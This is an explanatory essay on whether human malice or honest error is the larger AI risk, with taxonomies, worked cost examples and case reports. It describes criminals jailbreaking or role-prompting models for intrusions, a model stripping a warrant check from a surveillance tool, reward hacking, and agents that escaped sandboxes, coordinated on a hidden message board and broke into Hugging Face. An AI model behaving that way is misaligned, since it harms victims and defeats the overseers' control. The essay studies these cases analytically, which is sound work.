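# Human malice and honest error as sources of risk from AI

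## What counts as malice, honest error and unforeseen consequence?

Artificial intelligence (AI) can do harm because somebody intends it to, or because somebody gives an honest instruction and gets a result that nobody wanted. A criminal may clone the voice of a victim's relative to steal money. An office worker may ask an AI system to clear out old files and lose ones the business needed. Researchers disagree about which danger is larger. The answer affects where effort should go, because a measure against one danger, such as vetting users or writing clearer instructions, does little to prevent the other. AI systems may also knowingly act against the wishes of the people who made them, which is neither human malice nor honest error.

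Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, wrote about both worries when computers were new, starting with the worry about people. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) warned against "a purely selfish exploitation" of what machines could newly do. In the revised edition of 1954, he discussed the *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine, imagined by Père Dubarle, a Dominican friar. It would gather data on markets and opinion, predict how people would behave, and so let the state outmaneuver everyone else. Wiener thought such a machine was far too crude to take control of humanity by itself, but he feared its use "by a human being or a block of human beings" to increase their control over everyone else.

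*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) describes a failure in which nobody acts with malice. An owner programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt with a stock of bottles that nobody will buy. A learning machine that trains on war games could likewise win on points while sacrificing the country's survival, if the rules for victory differ from what people actually want for their country. Speed makes this worse, because the operator of a fast machine may learn too late that they should have switched it off. Wiener compared this operator to a patient whose muscles are sound but who falls over because they get no feedback about their position. He concluded that before we start a machine we cannot interrupt, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

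Wiener gave an early version of this distinction in the revised edition of his 1950 book. He wrote that a machine that cannot learn is completely literal-minded, like the talisman in W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, which grants a father's wish for money in the form of compensation for his son's death. A machine that can learn is more like the genie in the bottle, which doesn't have to decide as its owner would have. The talisman illustrates honest error, while the genie is closer to what researchers now call misalignment.

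### Sorting harms by who meant them

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, divides the risks more systematically. It sorts the risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI) into four areas according to which actor, if any, has bad intent. AGI here means AI that matches the best one per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks.

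In misuse, the adversary is the user, who deliberately has the AI system do harm against the developer's wishes, for instance by attacking critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the adversary is the AI system, which knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. For example, it might give confident answers that survive human checking even though it has the information to know they are wrong. Mistakes involve no adversary. An AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by taking actions with little supervision) running a power grid might overload a transmission line and cause an outage because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, where changing one person's behaviour or one system's design would not have prevented the harm.

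Shah and colleagues chose these areas because the remedies differ. A developer can keep dangerous abilities away from hostile users, and can monitor a possibly misaligned system much as a company monitors an employee it does not trust. Ordinary safety engineering handles mistakes, which Shah and colleagues consider a less likely source of severe harm. Structural risks mostly call for new norms and institutions. The researchers do not present the areas as a proper classification, since the areas overlap and leave some risks out. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help smuggle out a copy of itself, which would be both misuse and misalignment.

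Much depends on the word "knowingly", which Shah and colleagues use very broadly. A system "knows" the reason for a harmful output if that reason lies anywhere in the system or its training, even if the system could not put it into words. If an AI system jokes about death because it has no information that the user is at a funeral, the joke is a mistake, since the cause lies outside the system. When a lending model rejects applicants because of their ethnicity, the cause lies inside the model, so the paper classifies the case as misalignment, even though the model need not contain anything like a plan. Another source of misalignment the paper lists is "specification gaming", in which a system exploits a flaw in the goal its designers set. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), uses a still broader definition, which includes systems that work exactly as programmed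 while pursuing something other than what people wanted.

On either reading, Wiener's bottle factory could count as misalignment, and so could most of what a layperson would call an honest instruction gone wrong. That makes it hard to compare error with anything else. A stricter definition separates error from misalignment by limiting misalignment to cases where an AI system knowingly acts against what its developer or user intended. "Knowingly" means that the system had registered the intention and went against it anyway. Under this definition, the bottle factory is an honest error by its owner.

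The MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks described in published research, instead labels causes by entity, intent and timing. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, applies the same labels to real events and publishes their definitions. *Entity* is whether the source presents a human, an AI system or something else as the main cause. *Intent* is whether the harm was an expected or unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal. *Timing* is whether the harm occurred before or after deployment, when end users begin to use the system.

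The label "intentional" means expected, and a person can expect harm without wanting it, so a count of "intentional" incidents can include some that were not malicious. The label "human" doesn't specify motive either, since it covers both a careless choice of training data and a deliberately harmful design. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) traces these labels to a 2016 taxonomy of "pathways to dangerous AI", where they were used to sort possible risks, and points out that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently.

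### Betrayal, carelessness and bad luck

Google DeepMind's definition of misuse covers only what a user does against the developer's intent. It excludes a developer who wants to cause harm and a customer whose harmful plan the developer approves, and this gap matters for any discussion of power. The broader term "malicious use" includes all of these cases because it covers anyone who deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm.

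Treachery is malice by someone whom others have trusted with access or authority, such as an employee, a supplier, an official or a developer. Insiders may have the same motives as outsiders, but stopping them requires different defences. Filters on customers' requests don't stop an engineer who can copy or retrain the model. Shah and colleagues therefore want to limit how many people can access a model's weights, its trained parameters, on their own authority. Their plans for misaligned AI also treat the system as an untrusted insider, since an AI agent with passwords and permissions could do much of what a malicious employee could. The term "treachery" still applies only to people, though, because a misaligned system may be acting on a flaw in its training without anyone having meant harm.

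Unintended harms differ in how much someone could have known beforehand. Honest error is harm that follows from a well-meant instruction because the person or the AI system got something wrong. An unforeseen consequence is harm that nobody intended or predicted, even if every step went according to plan. Suppose a chemist asks an AI system to design a new compound, and the compound turns out to have destructive properties that no chemist had reason to suspect. Shah and colleagues would generally class this as a mistake, yet neither the chemist nor the system did anything a careful colleague would have corrected at the time.

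Negligence lies between malice and innocent error. A negligent person does not want the harm but takes too little care to prevent something they could have foreseen. Criminal lawyers often add recklessness, where the person sees the risk and goes ahead anyway. Everyday talk of "accidents" blurs these distinctions. One commenter on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, understood the post to mean that a large share of the danger of human extinction from AI comes from unintended but negligent events, which fall between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, the lead author of Google DeepMind's paper, observed in the same discussion that people call the Boeing 737 MAX disasters accidents and still blame Boeing for them. Grey and Segerie treat corporate indifference, in which a company accepts known risks for profit, as an amplifier of every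 other kind of risk and not as a separate category. Their approach reflects how widely indifference matters but makes it easy to leave out of a list of causes.

### A sorting test

Three questions settle most cases. Who wanted the harm? Who could have foreseen it? Whose change of conduct would have prevented it?

| Term | Who wanted the harm? | Who could have foreseen it? | Whose change of conduct would have prevented it? |
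|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | The person using the system | That person | That person's |
| Treachery | Someone with a position of trust | That person | That person's |
| Negligence | Nobody | Someone who took too little care | The careless party's |
| Honest error | Nobody | Nobody taking ordinary care, or only with facts they lacked | Whoever gave or carried out the instruction |
| Unforeseen consequence | Nobody | Nobody | Perhaps someone's, but they had no reason to change |
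| Misalignment | No person; the AI system acted against their intent | The AI system, and sometimes its developer | The AI system's, through its developer |
| Structural risk | Nobody, as a rule | Often many people | No single party's |

Suppose a man uses AI to imitate a company director's face and voice on a video call, and tells an accounts clerk to send £200,000 to a new supplier. The clerk sends the money. The clerk has made an honest error, and the company could have required a second signature, but the case is malicious use because the fraudster wanted the loss and planned it. The AI system did what its user asked. If the caller is the company's own finance manager, who knew which payments escape review, the case is treachery, and a better deepfake detector would address only part of the problem. The MIT labels are less decisive because their definition of AI as the responsible entity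 includes generating harmful content, so one coder might label the man as responsible and another the AI.

Suppose an engineer at a small retailer asks an AI agent to tidy the customer database by removing duplicates and anything obsolete. The agent finds a table that no program has opened for a year and deletes it. The table held the only copy of the firm's warranty records. This is an honest error because nobody wanted to lose the records and the loss could have been prevented. The engineer could have given a narrower instruction or made a backup, and the agent, which had no way of learning on its own what the table was for, could have asked first.

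Small changes in the facts would change how this case is classified. If the agent had read a note forbidding deletion and deleted the table anyway to finish the job, it is misalignment. If agents had already wiped two other tables that month and the engineer still let this agent delete without a backup, it is negligence, because the engineer could have foreseen the loss from the earlier ones. An observer who sees only the missing table cannot tell these versions apart. The evidence is in the agent's logs, the wording of the instruction and the engineer's memory of the previous fortnight.

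In the last case, a firm sells software that ranks hospital patients by urgency. Its own testers report that the software regularly underrates one kind of infection. The managers have promised a launch date, so they ship it anyway, and patients are harmed. The managers knew about the fault and could have waited, so this is gross negligence, and a criminal lawyer might well call it recklessness. It is not malice, because they did not want anyone hurt. Under Google DeepMind's four areas, the harm would probably count as a mistake, because the software had no information about its own fault, and the record would omit what the managers knew. Someone using the MIT scheme could make the opposite error and label the harm intentional because the firm expected it.

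### The objection from structure

The third question assumes that the outcome would have been different if somebody had acted differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) that this is often untrue. At the time, most analysts divided AI risk into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both labels direct attention to the last step in a causal chain, the person who abused the technology or the system that malfunctioned, and so to remedies that act only on that step. Similarly, after an avalanche it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set it off.

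Their historical example is the European railway system of 1914. On one well-known account, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis among largely defensive powers into a general war. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered. If the account is right, the railways contributed to a catastrophe even though they worked as designed and nobody misused them. AI could play a similar part if it made submarines and mobile missiles easier to track. A government that feared losing its nuclear forces to a first strike would have reason to escalate early in a crisis, and this might lead to a war in which no AI system took part.

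Zwetsloot and Dafoe also consider the reverse effect, that of competition on how people build AI. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision. Investigators later found, according to the article, that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its rivals, and were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

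The Uber case supports the objection only in part. Leaving the brake on would have prevented that death, so it is fair to class the case as negligence under the sorting test. But that label doesn't reflect that other engineers under the same pressure might well have turned the brake off too. The nuclear case is different because the test doesn't identify any single party to correct. Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered their view as a complement to the older labels, and the field has largely treated it that way. For example, Google DeepMind's 2025 paper, which Dafoe co-authored, treats structural risks as a separate area.

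The remedies differ too. Within a country, regulators and courts can penalize firms that cut corners, but no such authority has power over rival states. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, expected his country to adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage from fighting at machine speed. If officials elsewhere reason as he did, suspicion alone that one country has begun adopting them could lead all the others to follow.

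## How do malicious people use AI to do harm?

Malicious use begins with a person who has a motive, such as greed, revenge, politics or orders from a government. Most people with a motive never do much damage because they lack something they need. They may not know how to write software that breaks into a network, or they may need helpers who could refuse or go to the police. Those who have the skills and the helpers must still get past every physical and social obstacle before they can do damage. For example, an experiment has to work, a bank has to release the money, or a victim has to believe the story.

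AI mostly changes the middle of this chain. Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much more a person can do with an AI system's help than without it. Many of the clearest cases come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic's investigators look for uplift in an operation's speed, scale and depth.

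### How AI changes each link

AI lets more people attempt attacks. In the spring of 2026, one French-speaking activist used Claude to attack European political parties, news organisations and think tanks. The activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets and then, working alone, built a search engine for looking up people linked to a political movement by name. The whole campaign ran on access keys stolen from legitimate customers. Anthropic's investigators judge that campaigns like this would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier.

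AI lets people who could already carry out attacks do so more often. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it, went from a single stolen credential to full control of one company's cloud systems in about three hours. Another affiliate broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage had agents check whether security products could detect its malware and rebuild the malware until the products no longer detected it. An attacker whose malware was detected used to need weeks of work to replace it, but this group needed very little.

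Ready-made tools make these methods available to more people. In November 2026 the FBI warned that criminals were using a freely available security-testing program that connects commercial AI models to hacking software, according to *Κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, a Greek news report from enikos.gr. The operator names a target and the program works out how to reach it. Its developer had withdrawn it in October after reports of criminal use, but people who already had it could still use it.

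AI also reduces the need for accomplices, who want a share of the money, make mistakes and sometimes reveal the crime. To work out how much a company could pay, for example, a gang would once have needed someone who could read a balance sheet. Arutz Sheva's *כך ניסו האקרים רוסים לסחוט חצי מיליון דולר מחברה ישראלית* describes Russian hackers who stole about half a million files from a large Israeli company, gave them to an AI agent and asked it how much the company could pay. The agent estimated about $500,000 and helped write the demand. When the company replied that such attacks usually cost $60,000 to $80,000, the agent treated this as an opening to negotiate and advised the hackers to present the payment as a kind of insurance.

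Malicious people can also use AI in place of human accomplices who might object. In Mali, a consultant who was probably working with the state intelligence service used Claude to do most of the engineering for a surveillance platform covering roughly 25 million SIM cards. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from the part that compiles a dossier on any phone number. A team of human engineers might have included someone who objected or told a journalist. Losing that check is one reason people worry that those who control AI could use it to seize power.

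An AI system can also refuse to help. A Russian propagandist in the Central African Republic wanted to name real people as militants so that the security forces would target them. Claude would not help, and the propagandist switched to citing anonymous sources. Other users split a forbidden project into harmless-looking pieces, or took refused requests to a competitor's model.

AI helps less with the last steps of a harmful operation. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, but hardly any real readers responded. A weapons cell in northern Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance software for a rocket. The cell test-fired one, and within hours its members asked Claude why the test had failed. A Chinese app studio ran more than 4,700 AI personas on its dating apps. They talked to at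 least 25,000 people in two weeks of April 2026, but the studio still had to hire real people to appear on live video calls when users grew suspicious.

Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable or new, and acknowledges that they are not typical. It sees little of what happens outside its own models. It also has no comparison group, so its investigators can only estimate what the same people could have done without Claude. They found no attack that depended on an entirely new technique, and people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and handled the money. A person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious breaches.

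Skill still matters, but the useful skill has changed. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that technical ability no longer separated high-risk users from low-risk ones. The high-risk users stood out for orchestration, the ability to combine AI agents and tools into a working operation.

### Why an attacker is different from bad luck

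Counting attempts is a poor way to compare malice with error, because an attacker doesn't strike at random. The classic account of the difference is *Programming Satan’s Computer* (1995), by the Cambridge computer scientists Anderson and Needham. They studied cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages by which computers establish whom they are dealing with. Although such an exchange may have only two to five messages, researchers kept finding serious flaws in well-known protocols years after publication. One flaw went unnoticed for twelve years, and another, in a protocol that Needham had helped design, for seventeen.

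The flaw that went unnoticed for seventeen years lets an impostor relay messages between two honest computers and so pass himself off to one of them as the other. It works like a trick for beating a grandmaster at postal chess: play two grandmasters at once, one as white and one as black, and pass each one's moves to the other. Ordinary interference on the line would not produce this. Anderson and Needham concluded that a network in an opponent's hands is like a computer that gives answers "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". They called this Satan's computer, to distinguish it from Murphy's computer, which goes wrong by accident.

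One example is a fraud against a large British bank. The bank wanted its cash machines to work overnight while its main computers were busy, so it stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip, but it did not tie the PIN to the account number. A criminal discovered that he could put somebody else's account number on his own card and withdraw their money with his own PIN. Accidental damage to a card would almost never produce another customer's valid account number beside a working PIN, but the criminal could produce that combination whenever he liked, and he taught others to do it.

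Schneier (2001) argues in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson* that a reliable program has to survive random faults, while a secure one has to survive an intelligent person who keeps trying to make it fail in the worst way at the worst time. We can therefore learn a good deal about a program's reliability by testing it on typical cases, but rather little about its security.

Attackers can also keep trying. In DCNews' *Era Inteligenței Artificiale schimbă atacurile cibernetice*, Yossi Karadi, Israel's cybersecurity chief, argues that defenders have to stop every attack because attackers need only one success, and that AI increases this advantage by multiplying the attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after ten attempts and more than 99% after 500. This assumes that the attempts are independent, and defenders who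 learn from failed attacks can do better than it implies.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose people use an AI system a million times a day, it fails once in a million uses, and the average failure costs $10,000. Error then costs $10,000 a day. Suppose also that criminals try to exploit the system ten times a day, half the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. Malice then costs $5 million a day, or 500 times as much as error.

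In both cases the expected loss is the number of tries times the chance that a try ends in harm times the size of the harm. The criminals try 100,000 times less often than ordinary users, but each of their tries is 500,000 times as likely to end in harm, because they have looked for what makes the system fail. They also do 100 times as much damage when they succeed, because they save the trick for accounts with a million dollars in them. An honest user who finds the same fault by accident will usually have less at stake.

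The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The table shows how much each assumption would have to change, with the others held fixed, for error and malice to cause equal harm.

| Assumption | Value in the example | Value at which the two cost the same |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a day | 1 million | 500 million |
| Failure rate | One in a million | One in 2,000 |
| Average loss per failure | $10,000 | $5 million |
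| Attacks | Ten a day | Ten every 500 days |
| Share of attacks that succeed | Half | One in 1,000 |
| Loss per successful attack | $1 million | $2,000 |

The number of attacks looks like the weakest assumption, since ten serious attempts a day is a lot for one system. At ten a year, malice would cost $5 million a year and error $3.65 million, so a small change in another assumption could make error cost more. The assumed failure rate is also doubtful. One failure in a million uses may be realistic for a simple, well-tested task, but one in 2,000 does not seem far-fetched for an AI agent doing something complicated. At any higher rate, error would cost more than malice even with ten attacks a day.

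Many errors can also happen at once. If an update puts the same fault into every copy of the system and 1% of that day's uses fail, the errors cost $100 million, as much as twenty days of attacks. Estimates based on an average failure rate miss this possibility because they assume that failures are independent.

AI's effect is the difference between each total and what would have been lost without AI. If the same criminals would have carried out two attacks a day without AI, then AI accounts for $3 million of the $5 million. If human clerks doing the same work would have made ten times as many mistakes, the AI system is saving $90,000 a day despite its mistakes. People arguing about which danger is greater often compare the totals when they should compare these differences.

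Malice and error are rarely as separate as the example makes them. Anderson's *Why Cryptosystems Fail* surveyed retail banking and found that most frauds came from implementation errors and management failures, and very few from code-breaking. Anderson and Needham describe a prepaid electricity meter whose designers protected the amount of money on each token but forgot to protect the tariff. People could make tokens that priced electricity at a fraction of a cent per unit, which kept a meter running almost forever. The designers had made an honest mistake that thieves could exploit. Fixing such mistakes reduces harm from both error and malice, whereas arresting one thief leaves the flaw for the next.

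### The intrusions in Mexico

From December 2025 to mid-February 2026, someone used Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal data, including tax and voter records. The Israeli company Gambit Security uncovered the campaign. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), the intruder told Claude in Spanish to act as an elite hacker. The intruder also had it find weaknesses in government networks, write programs to exploit them and work out how to automate the theft.

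Accounts differ on how many people were involved. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* describes a small group, while TechRadar describes a single attacker who took hundreds of millions of citizens' records. The number of attackers affects how much AI seems to have helped, because stealing from nine agencies in under three months would be remarkable for one person but less surprising for a capable team.

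TechRadar also reports that AI generated and ran about 75% of the commands on the agencies' computers. This is good evidence that AI did much of the work, but weaker evidence of uplift, since experienced hackers might have typed similar commands themselves and taken longer. Estimating the uplift would require knowing how skilled the intruder was, and nobody has publicly identified the intruder.

In the same months, hackers used the same companies' models against the water and drainage utility of Monterrey, a large city in northern Mexico. They got into its office computers. They also tried to enter the systems that run the equipment, but OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026) records this only as an attempt. AI seems to have helped them far more with stealing the utility's files than with interfering with the city's water.

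### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, thieves took about $6.34 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, but North Korea rejects the accusation (Khaleej Times, *Binance hackers used fake job interview to compromise computer before $6.3-billion attack*, 2026). Binance's partners froze close to $3 billion within a day, and the exchange promised to cover its users' losses.

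*Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (Help Net Security, 2026) draws on Binance's own report to describe the attackers' preparations, which began in June. An engineer looking for an AI coding tool installed tampered software. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned the engineer's role and the names of colleagues who looked after the exchange's wallets. In September, a different engineer received a job offer through a genuine recruitment site. He had separate interviews with a supposed human resources officer and the "chief executive" of a company that did not exist. For a technical test, he then ran the interviewers' code on his work computer. The code contained malware that Binance's security software did not recognise.

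On October 20 the attackers used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two more engineers' machines. On one of them they found a credential that let them install software on Binance's systems. Nine days later they used this access to make the exchange's own signing service authorise the theft.

Ori Segal, the head of the security company Cybore, argues that little of this needed AI. In UA.News' *Expert says Binance’s internal AI was used in hack*, Segal lists an infected software package, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and overly broad permissions, none of which requires a language model. Segal sees one new element, which is that the AI tool belonged to the victim. Security experts mostly discuss the AI that hackers might bring, and pay less attention to tools that companies have already connected to their own systems. Anyone who takes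 over such a tool also gets its access. No employee betrayed Binance, but a defence against insider betrayal, such as limiting what any single account can do, might still have helped.

Segal is persuasive about the steps on the list, but it is less clear whether the thieves needed the AI tool to reach the other two engineers. They had months to work and had already found two ways in, so they might well have found another. Binance's investigation is still open.

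Early guesses about AI's role in a crime deserve caution. Many people first assumed that the Binance hackers had used AI to break in, but Binance's report described mainly traditional phishing, according to UNN's *Through a fake job interview*. A day after the theft, specialists interviewed for The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) said they saw no sign of AI, which also turned out to be slightly wrong. The same caution applies to two thefts in April 2026 that together took almost $600 million in cryptocurrency. Investigators at TRM Labs, which traces such thefts, told the Miami Herald that AI had very probably helped the hackers, largely because the attacks were so much more sophisticated than earlier ones. They may be right, but the Binance hackers stole ten times as much while relying mostly on older methods.

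The case also fits the argument about repeated attempts. UNN reports that Binance had stopped 57 attacks linked to North Korea in 2026. If those and the October theft were the only attempts, the defenders stopped 57 of 58 and still lost $6.34 billion, or about $109 million per attempt. Honest mistakes helped the attackers too. Segal points out that an employee who has been job hunting on a work computer has a reason to keep quiet when something goes wrong, and recommends that companies promise in advance not to punish anyone who reports an incident.

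### Measuring uplift

To measure how much AI helps people do harm, researchers have to compare people who have AI with similar people who do not. Most published figures lack such a comparison. Binance Research, the research arm of the cryptocurrency exchange, cites an estimate from the analytics firm Chainalysis that scams using AI take 4.5 times as much money each as other scams. AI may well make scams more profitable, but the best-organised gangs may also be the quickest to adopt it, in which case part of the difference would have existed anyway.

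A randomised trial avoids this problem because it assigns access to the AI at random. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public one in biology. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these participants, 76 had only the ordinary internet, while the other 77 also had the best language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the usual safety filters switched off. All of them received safety training, but nobody taught them other laboratory methods or told them which materials to use.

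Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is well within what chance would produce, so the trial found no significant uplift on its main measure. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. In the DNA assembly task, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials.

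But with only nine successes overall, the trial could not have detected a moderate effect. Other results lean towards a small benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, the simplest core task, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. So the data are compatible with AI somewhat lowering a novice's chances or more than doubling them, but they make a tenfold increase very unlikely.

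The trial measured what novices could do with mid-2025 models. Anthropic's newer assessment covers more capable models and more skilled users. Its tests of 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, clearly showed that they fell well short of giving a skilled user meaningful help with dangerous biological research. Anthropic says it cannot give the same assurance about its current models because the evidence is no longer certain. It therefore released its recent models, most notably Claude Fable 5, with tighter limits on biological questions whose answers could be used for either medicine or weapons.

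Five cases in the September report show scientists using Claude for this kind of dual-use work. One researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters limited that work to its weakest models, which the company judged had provided mainly clerical help. In another case, a customer of an illicit reseller used the stronger Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The proposed research was on how the family of viruses that includes smallpox evades the immune system. Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm, and does not consider the cases evidence of an imminent biological threat.

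The newer assessment does not contradict Hong and colleagues. A lack of manual skill held the students back, but a trained virologist already has that skill. A model that helps with design and analysis could therefore help an expert a great deal while giving a novice almost no help. A fair test of today's models would need a second trial that includes both experts and novices.

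## How does AI cause harm when the instruction was honest?

People who mean no harm can still give AI systems instructions that lead to it. The system may misunderstand the request, or understand it but lack a fact that would have changed what it did. It may optimise a score that only roughly matches what people wanted. It may also recognise the limits of its task and cross them to finish, which is misalignment even though the instruction was honest. Sometimes the system only gives a wrong answer, and the harm comes when somebody acts on it.

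### Misread requests and missing facts

Suppose the manager of a clinic tells an AI agent to cancel Friday's deliveries because the building will be closed that day. The instruction could refer to that day's deliveries or to the standing Friday order. The agent cancels the standing order, and two weeks later the clinic runs out of vaccines. The agent misunderstood what the manager wanted, and a one-line question would have prevented the harm.

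This is what people usually mean when they say that AI misinterprets instructions. The phrase fits Wiener's literal-minded machine better than the best current models, which have learned from so much human writing that they can usually infer what an ordinary request leaves out. They can still misread a truly ambiguous request, since only the manager knows which Friday order the sentence refers to. Such a mistake can also do more damage than it used to, because a chatbot would only have drafted the wrong email, and the manager might have noticed before sending it.

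OpenAI gives a borderline example in its technical report on the security incident of July 2026. During training, an agent had to publish a post with a particular update time on a practice social media site. The site had no way to set the time. Most people would have reported the problem, but the agent searched its computer, gave itself administrator rights and changed the time. It understood the instruction exactly but missed or ignored an unstated limit on how to carry it out.

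An agent can also understand a request and its limits but be wrong about the world. Shah and colleagues' power-grid agent overloads a line because it doesn't know about the maintenance. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported three real incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other people's computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic later explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment had connected it to the open internet.

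If Claude believed the testers, one false sentence turned a legitimate exercise into a series of break-ins. Reading the instructions more carefully would not have helped, because the instructions were wrong. More suspicion might have helped, since real websites may give signs that they are real. How to classify the case depends a good deal on whether Claude noticed any such signs. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, investigate the transcripts and interview its employees.

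### When the score replaces the aim

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning. The system attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score only approximates what the developers want, so a system can score highly without doing what they want. Exploiting this difference is called reward hacking, which is a form of specification gaming.

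OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes a well-known example from a boat-racing game. The designers wanted the boat to finish the course, but the game gave points for hitting targets along the way. The agent learned to hit the same targets repeatedly without finishing the race. It had no information that anyone wanted anything else, so the mistake was entirely the designers'.

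A more recent agent showed more awareness of what it was doing. OpenAI asked it to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but let it compare its version's outputs with the original's. The agent found a flaw in this setup that gave it access to the original, which it copied into its answer. In its written reasoning, it briefly considered whether this was allowed and decided that it was fine. The scoring program gave the answer a high mark, so training reinforced the trick.

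A rare trick can spread quickly during training. Suppose, hypothetically, that an agent cheats in 1% of its attempts, and that cheating earns full marks 90% of the time while honest attempts earn them 30% of the time. If each round of training makes a strategy more common in proportion to its average mark, the odds of cheating triple every round. After five rounds they have risen from 1 to 99 to 243 to 99, and the agent cheats in about 71% of its attempts. Real training is messier, and OpenAI says it patches the vast majority of the tricks it finds. But when its researchers reviewed training runs that had contributed to the July incident, they found that this kind of cheating had increased as training went on.

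The problem may not shrink as models become more capable. OpenAI has seen reward hacks grow more complex as its models improve. It also points out that developers often want an intelligent agent to find shortcuts, which makes it hard to say in advance which shortcuts are cheating.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several models could find and exploit flaws in software, to decide what safeguards they needed. It ran them as agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and switched off some of the protections its public products have. The agents got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol did some of it.

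The trouble had started during training in May, when an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet from online documents it couldn't open. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. The agent tried to get online through a shared service that supplied software packages. It failed, but it left a file there. Four days later, another agent that needed a missing file left a note on the service asking other agents for it. More agents found the notes and added their own, until the service became a message board. By May 26, some agents were using the service to reach the internet.

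People at OpenAI saw parts of this at the time. One team noticed an agent using the message board in late May. On June 27 a security alert led staff to a test run that was also using the board, and those on call advised that nobody needed to stop it. A week later the agents' activity crashed the shared service. The security team blocked the weakness it knew about and rebuilt the service, unintentionally erasing the message board. The leaders handling the crash did not realise how significant the board was. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7, and by the next day the agents had a new board and a new way onto the internet.

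The test itself made this behavior more likely. It contained 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's trials. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents rarely gave up, and those allowed more reasoning were more likely to join in.

Agents that could not solve their tasks looked for the answers elsewhere. On July 10 one of them found 14 Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them for the others. Over the next three days, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They divided up the work and sometimes obstructed each other. One wrote on the board that other agents had ignored its requests to pause.

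Some of the agents recognised that they had gone too far. OpenAI has published extracts from their chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. One agent wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but that the goal was the solution. Another wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes.

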